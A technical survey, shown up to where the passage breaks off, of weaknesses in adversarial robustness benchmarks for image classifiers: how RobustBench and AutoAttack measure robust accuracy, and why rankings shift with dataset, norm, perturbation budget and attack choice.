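# Weaknesses of robustness benchmarks: dataset dependence, single attack settings, untested transfer and simple rankings

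## What a benchmark of adversarial defences measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. A defence is a model, training method or added component meant to keep predictions correct on such inputs. Researchers have published many defences for image classifiers, and a benchmark compares them by running the same attack on each and counting the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The most widely used benchmark is RobustBench, a public set of rankings that began in 2020. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 defended models across four of those rankings.

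### Norms and budgets

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a classifier correctly labels one picture "horse", but outputs "deer" after an attacker changes some of the numbers, none by more than 8. A value of 120 could then be anywhere from 112 to 128. Most people would miss this change of shade, and the picture still shows a horse.

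Software usually rescales pixel values to between 0 and 1, so papers write this limit as 8/255, or about 0.031. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of an alteration. Four norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the alteration, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed.

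Budgets in different norms do not convert neatly into one another, because each permits alterations that the other forbids. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes an alteration of ℓ∞ size 0.031 and ℓ2 size about 1.74, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for these pictures. That ℓ2 budget allows each value to move only about 2.3 steps out of 255 if all of them move equally, but it also allows a single value to move half the scale if the others stay fixed, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

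### Robust accuracy and why attacks overstate it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. For a classifier $f$, test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a budget ε in the norm $p$:

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

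$\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise. δ is the alteration, which must also leave a valid image. When ε is zero, the formula gives clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right.

The condition "for every δ" is hard to check. At 8/255, each of the horse's 3,072 values can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate pictures, too many to check one by one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no efficient general method is known.

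So evaluators run an attack, which is a search for one δ that works. If the search finds one, the image counts as an error, and rightly so. If the search finds nothing, then either no adversarial example exists within the budget or one exists and the search missed it, and from the outside the two cases look identical. A failed search is not a proof. It follows that

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{share of images whose adversarial examples the attack missed.}$$

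The last term cannot be negative, so the accuracy measured under any real attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is.

The bound can change a lot even when the network stays the same. For a 2020 network with an unusual activation function, k-winners-take-all, the original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe how the standard attack suite they used reduced this to 18.50%, and how restarting one attack in the suite thirty times, instead of running it once, reduced it further to 7.40%.

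A certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the budget changes the label of a given image, and the share of images with certificates is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, one small five-layer network has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. The same network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For networks that were not trained for certification, the provable figure is often far below the true one, so RobustBench uses the upper bounds that attacks provide.

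### Kinds of defence and kinds of attack

Adversarial training, by far the most common defence on the leaderboards, generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model to label them correctly. Input transformation cleans or simplifies the image before it reaches the classifier. Randomisation makes part of the computation random, so what an attacker measures on one run may not hold on the next. Detection adds a component, before or alongside the classifier, that flags suspicious inputs.

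A threat model states what the attacker knows, wants and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full defended model and can calculate how its output responds to each input value. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker works out how the defence under test operates and designs the attack against it.

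White-box access is in principle the harshest condition, since an attacker with full access can always ignore some of it, but a defence can make the white-box search work poorly without removing the adversarial examples. One entry on RobustBench adds a block of differential equations to a network that was already robust. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under the standard white-box and black-box attacks. It fell to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%, when evaluators also tried adversarial examples computed on that network, without the block.

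### AutoAttack, step by step

Before 2020, most evaluations used projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at or near the original image and repeats two operations. It computes the gradient of a loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) and moves every pixel value a step in the direction that raises the loss. Then it projects the result back into the allowed region, which under the ℓ∞ norm means clipping any pixel value that differs from its original value by more than ε.

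Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many inflated scores to how people used PGD. One cause is the fixed step size, which each evaluator had to choose and which strongly affects the result. Another is cross-entropy, the usual loss. Its gradient shrinks towards zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, and computer arithmetic may then round it to exactly zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant can produce this state without changing any of its decisions. One defence they tested had 89.48% robust accuracy against an improved PGD with cross-entropy, but 0.00% when the same attack used a different loss.

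AutoAttack is their remedy: four attacks in a fixed order, with settings that nobody adjusts for the defence at hand.

APGD-CE, which runs first, is PGD with cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. It runs for 100 iterations, starting with a step of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole allowed region. To narrow the search gradually, it halves the step at preset checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled. After halving it, the attack resumes from the best image found so far.

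APGD-T keeps this search and replaces the loss. It aims at one chosen wrong class $t$ at a time and maximises

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

where $z_y$ is the model's score for the correct class, $z_t$ the score for the target, and $z_{\pi_1}, z_{\pi_3}, z_{\pi_4}$ the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiply every score by a thousand and the fraction stays the same, so the trick with the large constant no longer works. The attack makes nine runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 covers all of them.

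FAB-T, also a white-box attack, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label, rather than the worst picture within the budget. It approximates the border between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface and moves towards it. The image counts as broken if the alteration it finds is no larger than ε.

Square Attack comes last and uses only the model's output scores, not gradients. It changes randomly placed squares in the picture and keeps each change that improves the loss, for up to 5,000 queries.

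Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed on, so the final figure counts an image as correct only if all four attacks failed on it. Taking the worst case helps even when the attacks have similar success rates, because they often succeed on different images.

How much each part contributes depends on the defence. In July 2025, *Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, tested the sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with its components switched on and off. On an adversarially trained WideResNet (a common type of convolutional network) under the ℓ∞ norm, APGD-CE reached a success rate just under 29%, and APGD-T raised it to about 32%. FAB-T and Square Attack then added almost nothing, while the average number of passes through the network per image rose from about 1,440 to nearly 6,700. Two other adversarially trained models gave the same pattern. On a fourth network,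 whose defence works by obscuring gradients, Square Attack alone raised the success rate from about 76% to about 86%. A November 2026 paper on fast adversarial training, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, also found that FAB and Square Attack had no success on its models where the two APGD attacks had failed. The last two attacks are therefore something of a precaution, and they add a lot of computation for little gain when the defence is an ordinary one.

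### How RobustBench admits, scores and ranks an entry

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that can be tested fairly with standard attacks. Under the rules Croce and colleagues set out, the model's gradients with respect to the input must generally be non-zero, the same input must always produce the same output, and the model may not run an optimisation loop while classifying. The second condition excludes randomised defences. Submitters must also have a public paper and share the trained model, though an entry supported only by their own AutoAttack result can be listed temporarily as "unverified".

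The maintainers then measure clean accuracy and run AutoAttack at a reference budget, the single value of ε used for the ranking. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, it is 4/255 in ℓ∞. Earlier researchers chose these values to be small enough that the correct label should not change.

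AutoAttack also includes a partial check on its own results. Square Attack uses less information than the attacks run before it, so if it succeeds on images where they failed, the gradients were probably misleading. The software prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond the gradient-based attacks, and the leaderboard marks the entry as potentially unreliable. The rule was prompted by the k-winners-take-all network, whose robust accuracy Square Attack had lowered by more than ten points. A defence that defeats both gradient-based attacks and random search would not trigger the warning.

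Anyone may submit a stronger attack. If it succeeds, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as "best known" robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score. The CIFAR lists rank defences by the best known figure.

### The case for fixed settings

Adaptive attacks generally test a defence more thoroughly, and RobustBench's designers do not dispute this. But the RobustBench FAQ describes adaptive evaluations as very slow and, by definition, impossible to standardise. If an expert spends a month attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the results are not comparable. AutoAttack runs the same search on every entry, and Croce and Hein put its computing needs close to the average for the evaluations researchers were already running on their own defences.

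Fixed settings also prevent researchers from choosing a weak attack that makes their own defence look stronger. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers and got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in every case but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 of a percentage point. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases and thirty in 8. These gaps need not reflect dishonesty, since PGD with a poor step size looks much like PGD with a good one, and some of the researchers had tried to follow published guidelines. The problem persists outside the standard suite. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public libraries often contain rewritten attack code that nobody has checked against the original, and that papers enforce limits on computation unevenly. A standard test also fixes how results from different attacks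 are combined. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst case.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. The robust accuracy it measures is therefore an upper bound, which a stronger attack can lower. In 2022 *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* described a method that gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every one of nearly 50 defended models, with about a tenth of the iterations.

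### The rankings in 2026

Papers most often quote the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255. An undefended WideResNet scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The 2018 model that established adversarial training scores 44.04% under attack. The leader, a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, is a much larger WideResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. A 2023 network by Wang and colleagues leads the CIFAR-100 ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) names the same two leaders. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the leader of the other two rankings. This 2024 method adds an operator to an already trained robust network to flatten small variations in its internal signals.

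| Ranking | Leading entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | best known |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% | best known |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack |

The last column matters because the choice of attack can change the ranking. On AutoAttack scores alone, MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list too, with 75.28%. An adaptive attack lowered its score to 73.10%, which put it second. The attack combined APGD with BPDA, a technique that computes gradients using a smooth substitute for an operation whose own gradients are unhelpful. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records that the same attack lowered MeanSparse from 44.78% to 42.25%, again moving it from first place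 to second. The MeanSparse figures for ℓ2 and ImageNet in the table are AutoAttack scores, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

The CIFAR-10 list suggests that AutoAttack's bound is tight for conventional adversarially trained networks and looser for networks with an added or unusual component. The extra attacks that RobustBench records lowered the score by at most 0.13 points for the first group and by 0.37 to 11 points for the second. Two networks in the second group can have the same AutoAttack score but quite different true robustness, and the difference may go unnoticed until someone attacks them properly.

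The list is also incomplete. Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) had by then reported 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, well above the highest ImageNet score in Bunzel's count. The paper's model had a billion parameters and was trained on a billion images.

Even where the bound is tight, four weaknesses limit what a defence's place in such a ranking shows. The images come from a few collections, above all CIFAR-10, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questioned whether that choice was sensible. Each ranking uses one norm and one perturbation budget, although the order of defences can change at another budget, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes measuring whole curves in all four norms instead. AutoAttack generates new adversarial examples for each model, so finding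 out whether examples made for one defence also break another requires a separate test. Defences are ranked by a single number, which leaves out any loss of clean accuracy, the computation required and much else.

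## What mathematics shows about ranking at one perturbation budget

A defence that ranks first at 8/255 may not rank first at 4/255. Whether it does depends on how far each test image lies from the nearest input the classifier gets wrong, and a single robust accuracy gives little information about those distances.

### The robustness curve

Take a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a norm $p$. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the image's margin as the size of the smallest alteration that produces an error:

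$$d_f(x,y)=\min\{\|\delta\|_p : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

An image that the classifier already gets wrong has a margin of zero. The robustness curve, which Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed as a replacement for single scores, gives the share of images whose margin is at most ε:

$$R_f(\varepsilon)=P\big(d_f(x,y)\le\varepsilon\big)$$

This curve is the cumulative distribution function of the margins. On a test set, its value at each budget is one minus the robust accuracy, so it contains every score a benchmark could report in that norm. It starts at the clean error and never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation.

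A benchmark score gives one point on the curve of error against perturbation budget. The error must be at least as high at any larger budget and at most as high at any smaller one, but these bounds do not determine which of two classifiers has the lower error at other budgets. Scores at two budgets can sometimes determine the ranking at the budgets in between. If $f$ has a lower error at the larger budget than $g$ has at the smaller one, then $f$ has the lower error at every budget between the two.

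### How the order can reverse

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) starts with a toy case. Two classifiers, one with a smooth boundary and the other with a squiggly one, label every point in a small data set correctly. Half the points lie within ε of the smooth boundary and the rest lie more than 2ε from it. Every point lies between ε and 2ε from the squiggly boundary. At budget ε, the smooth classifier has a robust error of 0.5 and the squiggly one has 0. At 2ε, the smooth classifier still has 0.5 but the squiggly one has 1, so the choice of budget determines which classifier ranks as more robust.

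Their general theorem allows any number of such reversals. For any two disjoint finite sets of positive budgets, there is a distribution of labelled points on a line and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower robust error at every budget in the first set, and the second classifier does at every budget in the second set.

The proof gives each classifier its own vulnerable points. Classifier A outputs 1 for everything from $-D$ upwards, and classifier B for everything from $D$ upwards, where $D$ is larger than any budget in either set. Every point with label 0 lies to the left of $-D$ and every point with label 1 to the right of $D$, so both classifiers label all unaltered data correctly. A point just left of $-D$ is close to A's threshold but more than $2D$ away from B's. Within the budgets considered, an attacker can therefore make A err only on the left-hand points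 and B only on the right-hand points.

The two curves are now almost independent, because the distances and weights of the left-hand points determine A's curve and those of the right-hand points determine B's. The only constraint is that the weights add up to one. The order alternates if the points are placed so that A's error overtakes B's between one budget and the next, then B's overtakes A's by the budget after that, and so on.

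For budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4, let $D=10$, with a weight of 1/7 at −10.5 and 2/7 at each of −12.5, 11.5 and 13.5. The left-hand points are then 0.5 and 2.5 from A's threshold, and the right-hand points are 1.5 and 3.5 from B's.

| Budget | Robust error of A | Robust error of B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 0 | B |
| 2 | 1/7 | 2/7 | A |
| 3 | 3/7 | 2/7 | B |
| 4 | 3/7 | 4/7 | A |

Adding a second or third reference budget to a leaderboard therefore does not guarantee the ranking at other budgets, since the order can still be reversed at untested ones. Risse and colleagues state the result in their main text for any two disjoint sets of budgets, but their proof covers only finite sets. Some restriction is necessary, because curves that never fall have too few jumps to put A ahead at every rational budget and B ahead at every irrational one. This restriction hardly matters for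 benchmarks, which test finitely many budgets.

The more serious limit is that the theorem allows both the data and the classifiers to be chosen for the proof. It proves that reversals are possible but doesn't estimate how often they happen among defences that people train in practice. *Adversarial Frontiers* approached that question by counting rank changes among 30 such defences.

### Reversals without contrived data

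Reversals also appear in standard statistical models, not only in those designed to produce them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) finds the best possible classifier for two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, opposite means and the same covariance. This classifier is linear, and it generally changes with the attacker's budget.

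When the features have independent noise of equal size and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget β, the solution shrinks each feature's mean towards zero by β, stopping at zero, and weights the feature by what remains. Any feature whose mean is within β of zero gets no weight, because the attacker can shift that mean to zero.

Suppose one feature has mean 2, a hundred others have mean 0.2, and the noise has standard deviation 1. With no attacker, the best classifier uses all 101 features and errs on about 0.2% of inputs, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature errs on 2.3%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the first classifier's error rises to about 10%, but the second's rises only to 3.6%, which is the lowest any classifier can achieve at that budget. The ranking reverses at a budget near 0.12, where the two error curves cross.

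The reversal disappears if the attacker's norm matches the geometry of the data, which in this example means ℓ2. An ℓ2 attacker brings every input closer to either classifier's boundary by exactly the budget, so the classifier with 101 features stays ahead at every budget. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that when the norms match, the same classifier is optimal at all budgets.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, reached a related result with much weaker assumptions about the data. They studied how fast a learning method's worst-case excess error over a broad class of distributions can shrink as the number $n$ of training examples grows. For part of that class, they found a range of attack sizes at which no method can achieve both the best rate on unaltered inputs and the best rate under attack. The conflict comes from small regions where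 the correct label flips. A classifier that follows these regions makes fewer errors on unaltered inputs than one that smooths them away, but its longer boundary leaves more inputs within the attacker's reach.

Requiring the best ordinary rate can slow the adversarial rate only modestly. In the paper's one-dimensional example, with an attack radius of $n^{-1/2}$, the adversarial rate slows from $n^{-3/8}$ to $n^{-1/3}$. With a million training examples, the difference is a factor of about 1.8, ignoring constants. The theorem concerns the best achievable rates of learning methods, so it does not predict how any two particular networks will rank.

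### A reversal on CIFAR-10

Risse and colleagues then looked for reversals among five networks that other researchers had trained. All had the same small architecture, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. One was trained normally, and the other four used robust training methods. AT is adversarial training, and KW, named after Wong and Kolter, minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. MMR+AT combines adversarial training with a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training points, and MMR-UNIV applies a similar penalty in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms together. The table gives robust errors on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, so lower is better.

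| Training | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AT | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR+AT | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training is best at 1/255, third at 4/255 and worst at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but its reversal against KW is large, from 5 points ahead to 19 behind.

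These errors come from PGD, which may have missed more adversarial examples on one network than on another, so a crossing between two measured curves could in principle be an artefact of the attack. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), the paper behind most of these networks, provides independent evidence for AT and KW. On unaltered images, AT had the lower error, 27.04% against 38.91%. At 2/255, on the first 1,000 test images, attacks proved that AT's error was at least 52.5% and certificates proved that KW's was at most 48.0%, so KW had the lower error there, and a stronger attack could not change that.

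This evidence comes from a handful of small networks from 2018 and 2019. Adversarial training fails on 92% of images at 8/255, so its rank at that budget may matter little to anyone choosing a defence, but KW had already overtaken it at 2/255.

### What changes with the norm

A linear classifier assigns labels according to the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ is a list of weights. The distance from a point to its boundary has an exact formula:

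$$\text{distance in } \ell_p=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Only the denominator depends on the norm, and it is the same for every point, so changing the norm multiplies all distances by one constant. This stretches or squeezes the robustness curve horizontally without changing its shape. Göpfert and colleagues proved this for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and Risse and colleagues extended it to all ℓp norms with p ≥ 1.

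One norm is not enough to rank linear classifiers, because the constant relating a classifier's margins in two norms depends on $w$, so two classifiers' curves stretch by different amounts. Consider the points (1, 0.8) and (2, 0.4) in one class and their negatives in the other. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1$ has margins of 1 and 2 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. One that uses the sign of $x_1+x_2$ has margins of about 1.27 and 1.70 in ℓ2, but 0.9 and 1.2 in ℓ∞. The second classifier has higher robust accuracy than the first at an ℓ2 budget of 1.1 and lower at 1.8, but it is never higher in ℓ∞. Risse and colleagues draw a similar pair, whose curves also cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

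When the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the robustness curve can change with the norm. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The ℓ2 curve jumps from zero to one at a budget of 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise in steps because the points lie at various distances from the parabola in those norms.

A classifier that withstands every ℓ∞ alteration up to ε also withstands every ℓ2 alteration up to ε, because an alteration's largest single change never exceeds its Euclidean length. This guarantee is nearly useless for CIFAR-10, where robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ ensures robustness at only 0.031 in ℓ2, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget.

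The trained networks show the same sensitivity. Risse and colleagues found that an MMR+AT network trained for ℓ2 attacks was more robust than MMR-UNIV at 2/255 in ℓ∞. But MMR-UNIV was more robust at 0.1 in ℓ2, a common budget in papers of the time, even though the curves in the two norms looked much alike.

### Fitting a model to one budget

Most robust training uses a fixed budget, often the same one a benchmark later uses to test the model. Training can then move the decision boundary until many images have margins just above that budget. If 70% of a network's test images have margins between 8/255 and 9/255 and the other 30% have smaller ones, the network scores 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 0% at 9/255. A second network might also score 70% at 8/255 but lose only a point or two by 9/255, and a ranking at 8/255 would place the two networks equal.

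The curve would show the difference, because its slope at any budget measures how densely the margins cluster there. If many images have margins just beyond the training budget, the curve bends upwards at that point. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for MMR+AT networks on four data sets and saw a change of slope near the training budget on two, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The networks for both were trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They call the change a possible sign of overfitting. That caution seems right, because a bend shows where the margins cluster but does not prove that the training target caused the clustering.

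Researchers had worried about this before. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) refers to a "robustness cliff", a sharp drop when the attacker's budget slightly exceeds the one used in training. Its remedy is to increase the training attack's budget until the attack finds an adversarial example or the budget reaches a maximum. Ding and colleagues instead set each training image's budget equal to that image's current margin. Averaged over a range of budgets, their models had higher robust accuracy than models trained at one fixed budget.

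### Why averaging the curve does not settle the matter

A benchmark could average over all budgets instead of choosing one. The area between the robustness curve and the line at 1 equals the mean margin, which gives each defence a single number without a reference budget. But the mean can depend heavily on images that no plausible attacker could affect. In the toy case, suppose that the squiggly classifier's margins are all 1.5ε and that half of the smooth classifier's are 0.5ε. If the other half are 3ε, the smooth classifier has the larger mean, 1.75ε. If they are 2.2ε, it has the smaller mean, 1.35ε, although its errors at ε and 2ε are the same in both cases.

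A classifier that outputs "horse" for every picture is a more extreme case. It is right about every horse and no alteration can change its answer, so its margin on those pictures is infinite, and so is its mean margin. Average certified radius, a measure researchers commonly used to compare randomised smoothing defences, has the same flaw. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies a radius that grows with the share of copies giving the winning label. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a constant classifier can make the average radius arbitrarily large, given enough noisy copies.

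Changing the number of noisy copies per input can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On balanced data with two classes, they compared a constant classifier with one that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly. The constant classifier ranked first with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), second with 100 (0.750 against 0.756) and first again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

It is reasonable to keep a reference budget. If an application really limits attackers to 8/255, then robust accuracy at that budget is the right number to compare. It also takes less computation than a whole curve, which Risse and colleagues describe as computationally very intensive to approximate for large models. The mathematics only rules out treating the resulting ranking as a ranking of robustness in general. If two plotted curves cross, someone still has to decide which budgets matter for the data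 at hand.

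## Experiments that vary the attack's settings

Risse and colleagues proved that the order of two classifiers can reverse at any number of perturbation budgets, but they chose the data and classifiers to make this happen. Experiments are needed to find how often the order reverses among defences that people have actually trained. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They plotted two curves, one of accuracy against the perturbation budget with the attack's effort fixed, and one of accuracy against effort, counted in iterations or queries, with the budget fixed. Two defences that both end at zero accuracy tie on a leaderboard, but the second curve can show that one fell to zero after 10 iterations and the other only after 100.

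### One budget, four attacks

Even at a single budget, the models' ranking depends on the attack. The table gives the accuracy of five of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
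| RSE | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

PGD-AT is ordinary adversarial training, and TRADES is a variant of it. Convex is the method Risse and colleagues labelled KW. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the resulting predictions. ADP combines three networks trained to give diverse predictions.

FGSM and BIM are white-box attacks. FGSM takes one step of the full budget, while BIM takes many small steps and is nearly the same as PGD. NES and NATTACK use only the model's output scores, with up to 20,000 queries. NES estimates the gradient from the loss at randomly drawn nearby images. NATTACK learns a bell-shaped distribution around the image whose samples are likely to fool the model.

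RSE ranks first against NES at 79.7%, 13 points ahead of TRADES, but fourth against BIM. Dong and colleagues attribute its success against NES to its random predictions, which make the estimated gradients useless. For BIM they used the expected gradient instead of a single random one, and the attack then broke most of the images. The 79.7% therefore reflects how poorly NES searched. It overstates RSE's robustness even to attackers who can only send queries, because NATTACK works under the same restriction and cut RSE to 48.6%, level with PGD-AT.

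ADP shows what a single step can hide. It ties with PGD-AT under FGSM and falls 36 points behind under BIM.

The ranking also depends on the attack's budget. PGD-AT beats TRADES on unaltered images, but TRADES leads at budgets of 8/255 and 0.05, and PGD-AT leads again at 0.15. This second reversal matters little in practice, because 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the reference budget.

The ranking of RSE and Convex changes with the perturbation budget. Half of RSE's test images survive BIM up to about 4.6/255, compared with about 4.1/255 for Convex, but at 8/255 Convex is ahead by almost 11 points. The two accuracy curves therefore cross somewhere between 4.6/255 and 8/255. Ranking the defences by median distance, a common measure at the time, would give the opposite order to ranking them by accuracy at 8/255.

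These are old models, and Dong and colleagues deliberately included several that other researchers had already broken. They also used the same attack parameters for every defence and left testing the effect of changing them to later work.

### Thirty defences in four norms

*Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026), is the most thorough recent test of rank changes. It covers 20 defences for CIFAR-10 (labelled C1 to C20) and 10 for ImageNet (I1 to I10), with 1,000 images per model in each of the four norms.

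Scionis and colleagues first ranked the defences by AutoAttack at ten budgets instead of one. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places across the range. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

Some of that movement comes from very small differences. At 4/255 on ImageNet, I3 leads I9 by 53.9% to 53.8%, which is one image in a thousand. The large shifts in ℓ2 also arise partly because the ranking mixes models trained against different attacks. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences, twelve were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks and four only against ℓ2 attacks. At the reference budget of 0.5, C19, an ℓ∞ model, ranks fourth with 71.1% robust accuracy, while C8, which was trained against ℓ1 attacks, ranks 14th with 62.2%. Over the whole curve, C8 ranks third and C19 eighth.

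The four ℓ2-trained defences keep almost the same order whether they are ranked at 0.5 or over the whole curve. C11 is first and C5 last in both rankings. Only C2 and C13 swap, and they differed by a single image at 0.5. Rankings on a leaderboard limited to defences trained for its own norm might therefore be more stable than the figure of 17 out of 20 suggests, though four models are too few to be confident.

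### Getting the whole curve from one search

AutoAttack looks for an adversarial example within one given budget, so plotting a curve with it means running it again at every budget. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB-T, instead estimates each image's margin by looking for the smallest alteration that changes the label. If the smallest one it finds for image $x$ has size $d(x)$, the robust accuracy at every budget follows from one set of runs:

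$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big]$$

Like an AutoAttack score, $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at each budget.

Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD, the main component of AutoAttack, to add a strong minimum-norm attack. Their version, APGD-min, gives each image its own radius and adjusts it during the run. The radius starts from an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, calculated by treating the model as linear near the image. If the current altered image fools the model, the radius shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful change so far; otherwise, it expands.

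No single attack finds the smallest alteration on every image. The attack frontier combines a pool $\mathcal A$ of attacks by keeping the best result for each image:

$$d_{*}(x)=\min_{a\in\mathcal A} d_a(x)$$

The pool has seven algorithms, though not all work in every norm. Each run may take 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. Every algorithm is also run with each of the nine most likely wrong classes as the target, and most are run from five random starting points.

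Running all of this on each new defence would be slow, so the researchers built smaller ensembles with a greedy procedure. The procedure starts with no attacks, repeatedly gives more queries to whichever run brings the result closest to the frontier per query added, and stops at a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the ensembles on 17 defences and tested them on the other 13, where the average closeness to the frontier differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

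### The Defence Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing a reference budget, *Adversarial Frontiers* compares each one with a defence frontier. This is an imaginary model that, on each image, is as hard to fool as the best defence in the pool $\mathcal M$:

$$d_{\text{def}}(x)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M} d(x;f)$$

The Defence Optimality Index is the area under a defence's curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve:

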